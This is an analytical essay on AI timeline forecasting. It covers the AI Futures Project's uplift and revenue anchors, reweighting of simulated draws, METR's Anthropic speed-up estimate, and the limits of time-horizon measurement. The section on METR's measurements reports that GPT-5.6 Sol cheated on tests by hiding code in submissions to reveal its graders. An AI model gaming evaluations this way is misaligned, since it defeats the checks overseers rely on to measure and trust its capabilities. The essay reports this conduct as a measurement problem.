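Two surveys are weak evidence for a trend, and these two measured different things. The 1.25 is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. If they overstate the gain by the same factor each time, the doubling time is still right but the starting point is too high, and each halving of the true gain adds one doubling time to the wait.

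A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the more basic objection that any speed-up multiplied by zero programmers is zero, so a company would need evidence that AI can work without coders before letting them go. The reply was that AI is taking over coding work gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it. The reader's objection still matters when uplift is high. If automated tasks take no time, an uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the coding. Losing its AI would badly hurt the company, but if the last 5% of the work is essential, it could finish nothing without its human coders.

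### Three ways to set the requirement

In the full model, the part that turns effective compute into coding labour has three degrees of freedom. Today's uplift fixes one. The second is the spread of task difficulty. AI might learn most coding tasks early and the last few very late, or nearly all of them at about the same time. The third is the compute requirement for an AC, which is the effective compute at which AI alone can do every coding task.

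With the time horizon or revenue anchor, the program extends a trend until it reaches the level the forecaster associates with an AC, and takes the compute at that point as the requirement. With the uplift anchor, the forecaster states how fast uplift is growing today, and the program solves for the compute requirement. Both methods calibrate the requirement separately for each simulation draw.

The simplified arithmetic from the December example illustrates the uplift version. There, an uplift of 2 means that AI does half of the coding. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a doubling every five months is a doubling every 0.42 OOMs. Only one S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 105% has that height and slope today, and it reaches 100% after another 1.9 OOMs. The table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest estimates of present uplift from the first section.

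| Uplift today | Doublings to an uplift of 20 | AC in the simple model | OOMs to AC on the S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | spring 2030 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 | 1.4 |

Present uplift barely affected the arrival date in the December version, but under the new anchor it moves the simple model's date by two and a half years. A good measurement of uplift would now be very informative, but uplift is one of the quantities outsiders measure least accurately.

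For the revenue anchor, the forecasters fit an exponential curve that links the ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, which takes roughly a year. They expect growth to slow soon, to a median of five to seven times a year. They also guess how much a company that had just built an AC would earn. If that were a hundred times today's revenue, a figure made up for illustration, revenue would take 2 years to reach that level at tenfold annual growth and about 2.6 years at sixfold.

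Because revenue is linked to capability instead of the calendar, the forecast slows down if data centre construction does, but other factors still affect sales. One reader trusted this anchor least, because much of the revenue in 2026 came from corporate pilot projects and supplier-financed compute deals, both of which can grow without AI improving. Another noted that competition between several strong companies could hold revenue down however capable their systems became.

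### Counting AI's help twice

While adding the anchors, the AI Futures Project also corrected an approximation in the older method. The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute lies behind each doubling of the time horizon. The older method calculated this as if effective compute were growing at the rate it would have without AI's help in research. That was nearly true while AI gave little help, but the group now thinks AI speeds up research noticeably.

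The old code counted AI's contribution twice, because the observed horizon trend already includes it. Suppose horizons double every four months, and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year from people alone but 1.2 with AI's help. The old code would calculate that each doubling takes 0.33 OOMs, when it takes 0.4. If an AC is twelve doublings away, the old code would require 4 more OOMs instead of 4.8. The simulation then includes AI's help, so effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year or faster. At 1.2, the AC arrives after 40 months instead of 48.

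The mistake grows with time. It would have been small with AI adding 10% to the pace of progress, but it becomes serious just when the model's central mechanism starts to operate.

### Whether three similar answers are three pieces of evidence

Each forecaster weighted the three anchors, and the overall forecast mixes the three sets of draws by those weights. Kokotajlo gave uplift about half the weight. His uplift-anchored draws alone have a median AC date of October 2027, seven months before the simple model's date, because the full model includes AI's help with research and a doubling time that shrinks as uplift grows.

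The anchors gave quite similar dates, which struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied. He took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. Combining the forecasts as a mixture does not produce that extra confidence. If three methods each give the same median and a standard deviation of two years, their mixture also has a standard deviation of two years. If the methods were independent measurements, multiplying their likelihoods would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.2 years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would be 1.9 years.

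The three anchors are probably highly correlated. They all use the same assumptions about future compute and staff and the same equations for research, so if effective compute grows faster than the model assumes, all three dates move earlier. The same three people also chose the parameters for each anchor. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. The anchors' agreement shows that the forecast no longer depends on one disputed trend shape, but it is weak evidence that the date is right.

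The August forecasts, after each person's adjustments, were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an AC by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In an AI Futures Project reply to a reader, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference between him and Kokotajlo is intuitive, though they also use some different parameters. Kokotajlo feels that extrapolating progress in coding agents leads to an AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. If he is right about the difference, reweighting on shared data would not bring them together, because neither man's intuition is a parameter in the simulation.

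### Grading the scenario's pace

Kokotajlo had a fourth method. It compares the real world with *AI 2027* itself, asks what fraction of the scenario's speed reality has managed, and stretches the rest of the scenario accordingly. The scenario began in April 2025 and reaches an AC at about the start of 2027, so the formula is

arrival = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ pace

At a pace of 75%, the AC arrives in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the group graded the pace at about two thirds in February. By August the grade was 70 to 90%, which puts the AC's arrival between March and October 2027. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier because of the August grade.

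This is per-draw calibration with a single draw, in which the only adjustable parameter is how fast the scenario unfolds. It can't favour one kind of future over another, and it assumes the scenario has the right shape. In *AI 2027*, progress accelerates because AI does more and more of the research. A shortfall in AI's early contribution should therefore delay later events by more than a constant factor, which the formula can't represent.

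The result also depends heavily on which predictions the group grades. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that in the earlier grading, which averaged 65%, uplift was 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while revenue was 80%. Benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average substantially. Using 17% as the pace in the formula puts the AC's arrival in mid-2035. The group replied that revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction. It also attributes part of the low uplift score to having lowered its own estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

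Part of the rise between February and August reflects changes in grading rather than faster progress. In August the group dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and compute and graded public and internal uplift separately. It kept its least accurate prediction, for a survey measure of public attention to AI, which has little bearing on when AI will write all the code.

### Halstead's reweighted rollouts

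Brendan Halstead published his own parameters for the first time in August, and he accounted for his disagreement with the model more formally than his colleagues did. With his parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He then reweighted the rollouts (simulated futures) so that their AC dates matched his adjusted distribution.

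Each draw's weight is the probability Halstead gives its AC date divided by the probability the model gave that date. Grouping the dates into three periods and rounding "nearly 90%" to 90% shows roughly how this weighting changes the results. The figures in the last column are invented.

| AC arrives | Model's probability | Halstead's probability | Weight per draw | Chance that TED-AI follows before 2032 |
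|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | 80% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 30% |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 20% | 2 | 0% |

The chance of TED-AI before 2032 falls from 62% to 54%, although Halstead stated no new view about that period. The effective sample size is still about 90% of the number of draws, so the adjustment reduces precision very little.

In the terms of the whale studies, this is melding that gives no weight to the dates implied by the inputs (α = 0). The model still has some influence, because Halstead's opinion already takes it into account, but readers cannot tell how much. This is the clearest published case of reweighting a timelines simulation, but the weights come from his judgement and involve no likelihood of observed data.

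Reweighting has an advantage over adjusting each milestone by hand, because every draw keeps its own sequence of events. One reader noticed that Kokotajlo's adjusted median for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was December 2028, while his median for TED-AI was November 2028. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should not come before one that only replaces researchers. Separate adjustments can easily produce this ordering, but reweighting cannot if SAR comes before TED-AI in every draw.

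The drawback is that the draws that gain weight are late for different reasons than Halstead's. Halstead doubted the model because of unknown problems and the possibility that AI will become less useful if its honesty and judgement improve more slowly than its technical skill. None of the simulations include such a bottleneck. Their late draws result from other factors, such as slow growth in uplift, which persist after the AC. If a bottleneck instead disappeared once somebody solved it, a fast takeoff could follow.

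He adjusted takeoff separately. The model doesn't include AI speeding up chip research and production, so he gave each draw a maximum time from AC to TED-AI, equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. An eight-year takeoff therefore stays at eight years half the time and otherwise shrinks to five or two. With 25% probability, he also imposed a minimum of six months to allow for real research steps that the model omits. The group had just found one such step, the time needed to retrain systems before a new algorithm is useful, and added it to the model for everyone.

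### A forecast for a world without pauses

The August post also made all the dates from then on conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

That makes them less directly comparable with earlier forecasts and harder to check. Days after the post, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September the heads of several leading developers supported a call for a voluntary slowdown. A two-week pause hardly matters for a median fifteen months away, but a longer pause would matter.

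Suppose Kokotajlo's median date, November 2027, passes without an AC. If nobody had slowed down, a forecaster would discard the half of the simulated draws that reach AC by then. But suppose half of those draws arrive in the last six months before the date, and the forecaster sees a 40% chance that pauses delayed the industry by six months. The draws in those six months then keep a weight of 0.4, so the forecaster removes only 40% of the total weight instead of 50%. The longer and vaguer the pauses, the less a missed date counts against a forecast. Quantities that a pause distorts less, such as how much coding uplift a system of a given capability provides, would be a better test of these forecasts.

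### November: filtering on METR's estimate

METR published its report on Anthropic less than three months later, and the group made its largest revision since 2025. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This fits METR's two main figures, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7. Speeding up overall progress by 1.7 is a far larger effect than an uplift of 1.7 for coders, which in the December model would speed up software research as a whole by a factor of only about 1.1.

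The forecasters kept the existing model and its parameter distributions, and selected the draws that matched METR's estimate. This is rejection sampling on an outside estimate that METR reached after the forecasters had set their distributions, so it is much closer to textbook conditioning than Halstead's reweighting is. The median date for an SAR among the surviving draws is February 2027, compared with Kokotajlo's August median of December 2028. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because most draws that reach 1.7 by November rise faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

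The other methods in the update are simple extrapolations, most of which ignore further acceleration from AI.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Model filtered on a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift that each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
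| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

All of these lean on data from one company.

The filter selected draws from the far tail of the model. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 draws would qualify. The filter also treated METR's estimate as almost exact, although METR gave a wide range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration.

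An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the November speed-up is 1.1 in 50% of the August draws, 1.3 in 35%, 1.5 in 11% and 1.7 in 4%, and that the estimated speed-up is 1.7 with a standard error of 0.3. Reweighting gives these groups weights of 20%, 42%, 26% and 12% respectively, while the filter puts all the weight on the draws at 1.7. Allowing for measurement error would keep most of the weight on draws with a slower present pace, and the SAR date would move by much less.

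However, that calculation assumes the August distribution is right, and a result with a prior probability under 4% is a reason to doubt it. Lifland and colleagues considered possible errors in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion about which was at fault. The uplift anchor is one candidate. In August, the forecasters had moved Mythos Preview back onto the long-term capability trend, which lengthened the doubling time of uplift from 2 months to 3.5. METR's finding of faster progress since October 2025 suggests that Mythos Preview's jump was part of a faster trend. Dividing 3.5 months by 1.9 gives 1.8, close to the raw figure. With that doubling time and Kokotajlo's other medians, the simple model would have put the AC in spring 2027.

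Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in a document six weeks before the report, so part of the November revision was overdue.

All the forecasters in the update judged that an SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Lifland's SAR median had been around 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline.

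How far to follow the group depends partly on evidence outsiders cannot inspect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that METR's report "is missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from other companies. It finds that the length of real internal research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's horizons would predict, and that the gap is widening.

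## 2026: evidence that fits several sets of parameters

The forecasters who filtered their draws on METR's report could not say which part of their model had been wrong. This was partly because a measured trend often determines only a combination of parameters, not the value of each one, as with the benchmark in the nine-draw example. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable. More data of the same kind will not separate them, and after reweighting, the forecaster still has to rely on her original beliefs to choose among the values that fit.

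### One trend, two unknowns

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a clear case. They assume that a system's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithms, so

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of algorithms)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. METR measures the left side, and Epoch AI estimates the growth of training compute. That leaves one equation for two unknowns, γ and the growth of algorithms.

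To find γ separately, Whitfill and his co-authors compared systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family the algorithms are the same and only the compute differs. They got a γ of about 0.45, so ten times the compute lengthens the horizon by a factor of 2.8. Rearranging the equation then gives the growth of algorithms:

growth of algorithms = growth of horizon ÷ γ − growth of compute

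Their estimate is 1.27 a year in natural-log units, or a factor of about 3.5. The 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 3.61, or from about a doubling to a 37-fold gain each year.

The table gives the γ implied by each end of that interval and by its middle. The calculation uses a horizon doubling time of 196 days (METR's figure for the whole period since 2019) and 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute.

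| Growth of algorithms (log units a year) | γ needed | Algorithms' share of horizon growth | Doubling time if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.59 | 31% | 300 days |
| 1.27 | 0.47 | 46% | 269 days |
| 3.61 | 0.25 | 71% | 230 days |

All three rows have the same past growth. Their forecasts differ only when one input changes without the other, as in the last column, where compute growth halves and algorithmic progress continues at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues doubt that it would. In their model, algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth and gives a doubling time of 392 days in every row. With OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029.

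The shape of the relationship is also uncertain, because two families of models are too few to determine whether γ is constant or shrinks as compute grows. A shrinking γ fits both families slightly better than a constant one. With a shrinking γ, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years rather than two.

Separating the unknowns requires a period in which they did not move together, but compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. METR's finding about Anthropic is more useful because benchmark progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 while training compute grew no faster than before. If γ stayed the same and the index behaves like a log horizon, faster algorithmic progress must account for the whole speedup. Algorithmic progress would have had to speed up by a factor of 3.9 in the first row of the table, 3 in the second and 2.3 in the third. Estimating how much algorithmic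 progress has sped up therefore requires knowing how fast algorithms were improving earlier.

### Why the estimates of algorithmic progress are so wide

Ho and colleagues ran into the same problem. Multiplying or shifting the whole capability scale in their model changes no prediction, so these two kinds of non-identifiability are harmless, and they removed both by fixing one benchmark as the reference. The harmful kind appears when they divide progress between compute and algorithms. That division depends on how much capability rises per unit of log compute, which they estimated from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models.

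| Family | Capability gained per log unit of compute | Implied algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× |

If added compute raises capability less, algorithms must account for more of the observed progress. The average slope implies algorithmic progress of about 6× a year, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Epoch's researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to drop it. Llama 3.1 is also one of Whitfill's two families, so the overlap between the two intervals is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

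Both methods assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, an assumption Schneider-Joseph had questioned in Davidson's model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites work that retrained old model designs with and without each innovation. That work accounts for a gain of about 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of 2.6 is independent of scale, which comes to 0.09 log units a year. Three other estimates he uses lie between 0.92 and 1.17.

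### Can compute replace researchers?

Forecasters also disagree about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to research can replace another. At 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as when each truck needs one driver. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for having almost none of the other.

Tadepalli cites two estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour. Counting all research compute gives 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Counting only experiments at the scale of the largest models gives −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which is effectively zero. Both estimates use the same companies' records, and the result depends on what the researchers count as compute. Models of AI-driven growth mostly assume values between these two for substitution between tasks, such as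 0.5, 0.61 in GATE and 0.67 in Davidson's model. The AI Futures Model's median ρ of −0.155 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87.

The table shows how experiment output varies with these values under the AI Futures Model's formula. It holds compute fixed and, for illustration, gives compute and labour equal weight. The first column of results uses the 1.34-fold rise in effective coding labour that the model's median uplift implied for late 2025.

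| Elasticity | Output with 1.34× labour | With 100× labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 1.15 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 0.87 | 1.16 | 6.7 | 87 |
| 2.58 | 1.17 | 35 | no limit |

Nobody could use present-day speed-ups to distinguish between these values, except for the extreme case of zero. Draws with elasticities of 0.61 and 2.58 would keep practically the same weight after any measurement of research in 2025, even though they imply very different outcomes once AI labour becomes abundant.

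As a rough guide, the date of an Automated Coder under the horizon anchor depends mostly on the horizon trend and its endpoint, and little on the split between compute and algorithms. In a draw where software improves faster, each doubling of the horizon takes more effective compute, but effective compute also grows faster, so the two effects nearly cancel. The split matters more when compute growth slows, or when AI starts to speed up research, because AI mainly speeds up algorithmic progress. Substitution has little effect before the coder arrives and a large effect afterwards.

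Tadepalli's simulation concerns only what follows. He asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating with compute and human staff held fixed, and finds that two quantities must both exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research staff

capability returns = (k × s × growth of horizon) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

Efficiency here means how much research a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do. The share of horizon growth due to software is s, the elasticity between research tasks is σ, and k is how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. When k is 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work. Each input is sampled from a range.

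| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency (log units a year) | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Rarity of long tasks, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

Here too, the results depend only on combinations of parameters. A k of 1.31 with a σ of 0.61 gives the same capability returns as a k of about 0.65 with a σ of 0.81, and both pairs lie inside his ranges. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his 200,000 draws, but he warns against reading that as a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. He also leaves out experiment compute, which could be the tightest constraint, judging by the −0.10 estimate.

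He then calculated how much of the uncertainty about that yes-or-no outcome would disappear if someone learned one input exactly. In this model, learning the growth of efficiency would remove 45%, and learning the growth of staff would remove 11%. Learning the growth of time horizons, METR's best-known measurement, would remove none, to two decimal places, even though it matters a lot for the coder date.

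### A simpler model and an argument about uplift

Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR avoids the conversion from horizons to automation by starting with automation itself. It has two equations:

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

log-odds of f = v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)

S is software efficiency, L is human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. The factor 1/(1 − f) is the uplift formula from the December example. E is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks. The log-odds of f, ln(f ÷ (1 − f)), are 0 when f is 50%, 1 at 73% and 4.6 at 99%.

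The date can be worked out roughly by hand. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and the middle of that range has log-odds of −0.5, so 99% is 5.1 units away. Each unit takes 1/v natural-log units of effective compute, and he sampled 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Software grew fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, which together make 2.56 log units. The wait is then 3.0 years at the low end, 5.7 in the middle and 8.4 at the high end, or early 2029, late 2031 and mid-2034. The full simulation adds AI's help with research and slower compute growth after 2029, and its median falls in 2032. (Kwa's summary gives late 2032 and his list of results mid-2032.)

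A high β, which makes software harder to improve, and a slow conversion of effective compute into automation delay this date most. The date falls after 2036 only when both are present. The balance between labour and compute has little effect, because both grow quickly throughout.

Kwa hoped that data on uplift would narrow forecasts more than time horizons can, and he argued this with the AI Futures team after publishing. He reasoned that uplift was perhaps 1.6 at the start of 2026, so AI did 37.5% of the work, up from at most 20% a year earlier. The log-odds of that share had therefore risen by about 0.88, and at that rate AI would do 95% of AI research when its horizon is about 14 years, much shorter than the 125 years that Lifland's median required. On this reasoning, the late dates, including the 2049 from one setting of the AI Futures Model, should already lose weight.

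The reply was that evidence on present uplift and its trend was very limited, and that the S-shaped curve was an assumption. Kwa's range for uplift was 1.4 to 2.5. Repeating his calculation across that range, with 20% at the start of 2025 in each case, shows how limited the evidence is.

| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Share automated | Years to 95% at the pace of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 8.2 |
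| 1.6 | 38% | 3.9 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 1.4 |

Uplift also does not determine what share of tasks is automated. An uplift of 1.8 implies that 44% of tasks are automated if automated and human tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, as Kwa assumes. It implies about 32% if they can substitute slightly, as in the AI Futures Model, and AI coders are abundant.

Both sides agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026, though they may have disagreed on how likely that was. The team adopted an uplift anchor that August. Kwa accepted that better data had to come first. The best later source, METR's work at Anthropic, gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration.

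### The limits of METR's measurements

Time horizons are also hard to measure for frontier AIs. METR gives an AI more than a hundred tasks that skilled people have attempted, fits a curve to its success rate by task length, and reports the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This requires tasks long enough for the AI to start failing, but The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Most of the long tasks have only estimated lengths, because no person completed them under test conditions. Tadepalli counts five tasks with measured times among the 31 rated at eight hours or more.

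In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its standard setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. Scoring the cheating attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gives a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), but removes all the data on several long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, although it judged from other benchmarks that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

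The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks and start year. On its current set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older set. Much of the difference came from remeasuring existing systems: the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* summarised the recent pace as tenfold growth a year, which is a doubling every 110 days.

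Doublings of an AI's time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs almost in a straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

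METR published newer measurements on 20 November. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. When METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

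The estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic has the same weakness, since the index behind it consists of tasks that are easy to check. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look like an acceleration. To test how reliably accelerations can be detected, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores with and without a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. Their method usually caught a real doubling within two or three months, but it also reported one in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, a reported one would favour acceleration by at most 2.6 to 1.

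### How the choice of reading changes the weights

Two hypothetical draws start with equal weight. Horizons double every 7 months in the slow draw and every 4 months in the fast one. The forecaster measures growth in doublings per year, with a standard error of 0.5. For the single reading of GPT-5.6 Sol, the hypothetical slow draw instead has a simulated horizon of 12 hours for June 2026 and the fast one 48 hours, with a standard error of one doubling. The likelihood formula from the nine-draw example then gives these weights.

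| Reading | Weight on the fast draw | Same, with the error twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days (since 2024) | over 99.9% | 90% |
| Doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | 90% | 63% |
| Doubling every 196 days (since 2019) | 7% | 35% |
| Sol at 11.3 hours | 10% | 37% |
| Sol at 71 hours | 96% | 69% |
| Sol at 270 hours | 99.9% | 85% |

Changing the start date or scoring rule can turn near-certainty of one kind into near-certainty of the other. The standard errors in the middle column cover sampling noise but not uncertainty about which reading is right. METR's interval for 71 hours spans almost ten doublings, which suggests a standard error closer to 2.5 doublings. Using that standard error lowers the 96% to 62%.

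A forecaster can partly avoid the start-date problem by comparing each draw with every data point since 2019 instead of with a fitted trend. A draw whose growth speeds up in 2024 can then gain weight if it fits the data. To do this, she has to run the model back to 2019 and decide how closely the errors of neighbouring points are related. She can't avoid the scoring-rule problem this way, and can only give each rule a probability and average the likelihoods. With a probability of one half on METR's usual rule and one quarter on each of the others, the fast draw ends with a weight of 36%.

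### When every draw shares the same mistake

Each draw's weight depends on how well it fits the data relative to the other draws. If all the draws contain the same wrong equation, the weight concentrates on the draw that best compensates for the error, and further data make the forecaster more confident in that draw.

Fithian's flat stretch is an example. Suppose horizons normally double every 7 months but double four times in one year while AI crosses the easy region between 2 and 30 minutes. Both draws above assume that all doublings are equally hard. With a standard error of 0.5, that year's data favour the fast draw by more than 4,000 to 1, so the forecaster gives the slow draw almost no weight. When the easy region ends, growth returns to the slow draw's pace. She would not have noticed the problem by checking the size of the likelihood, because the fast draw missed the data by only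 two standard errors.

Real models may contain such an equation. In every draw of the AI Futures Model, coding automation depends on a single measure of ability, which comes from tasks that a program can check. If AI improves much more slowly at work that needs judgement, as METR's newest tasks and Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data suggest, even draws with the right horizon growth automate coding too early. No parameter in the simulation represents this difference, so reweighting the draws would have to account for it through another parameter, such as a longer required horizon.

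The simplest protection is to reduce the likelihood's influence by tempering it, which means raising each draw's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before computing the weights. A power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 ignores the data. In the example, a power of 0.25 reduces the odds from over 4,000 to 1 to about 8 to 1. With normally distributed errors, this is the same as doubling the standard error, so the last column of the table above also shows the result of tempering at 0.25.

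Tempering is easy to apply and leaves more draws with meaningful weight, but it weakens good evidence along with bad and never changes which draw fits best. The forecaster also has to choose the power. She could condition on data up to 2024, check how often the 2025 data fell inside the predicted ranges, and lower the power until the ranges contained the data as often as they should. But a few years of data allow very few tests of this kind.

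A wider error term is more selective, since the forecaster can, for example, add a little error for training compute and much more for horizons above 16 hours. Wilkinson's approach treats the model's own faults in this way. But model error tends to push many observations in the same direction. Suppose ten measurements each have an independent error of 0.5 and all share a further error of 0.5. The standard error of their average is 0.52, but treating the shared error as independent would give 0.22. Tripling the number of measurements would barely reduce the correct standard error.

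A generous error term introduces a new form of non-identifiability. An actual acceleration looks much like a fault in the model, so the draws that predicted it gain little weight. A forecaster who allowed for large model error in the summer of 2026 would have updated less on METR's November estimate than the AI Futures group did. Whether that was prudent or too slow depends on how much of the speed-up was real, which she could not have determined from the data alone.

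Neither method can add a future that no draw contains, but mixing several models can. Each model's weight is its initial probability times the average likelihood of its draws. In the April 2025 forecast, this weighting meant that the old time horizons favoured shrinking doubling times over constant ones.

That average penalizes vague models. Suppose one model allows anything from 1 to 7 doublings a year, another allows 2.5 to 3.5, and METR then measures 3 with a standard error of 0.5. Both ranges include 3, but the measurement favors the narrow model by about 4 to 1. That advantage is spurious if the modelers chose the narrow range after seeing the trend. Some forecasters prefer to set the models' weights by hand, which keeps the early and late tails of the forecast but means the data can't shift weight between models.

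Mixing models also takes a lot of work, because they must simulate the same measured quantities and reach the same milestone, and the published ones forecast different milestones. The published models also borrow from one another. Kwa built his model from the AI Futures Model, and Tadepalli took his substitution value from GATE. None of Kwa's, Tadepalli's or the AI Futures Project's models has training data as an input, so if companies run short of it, a mixture of all three would miss the slowdown.
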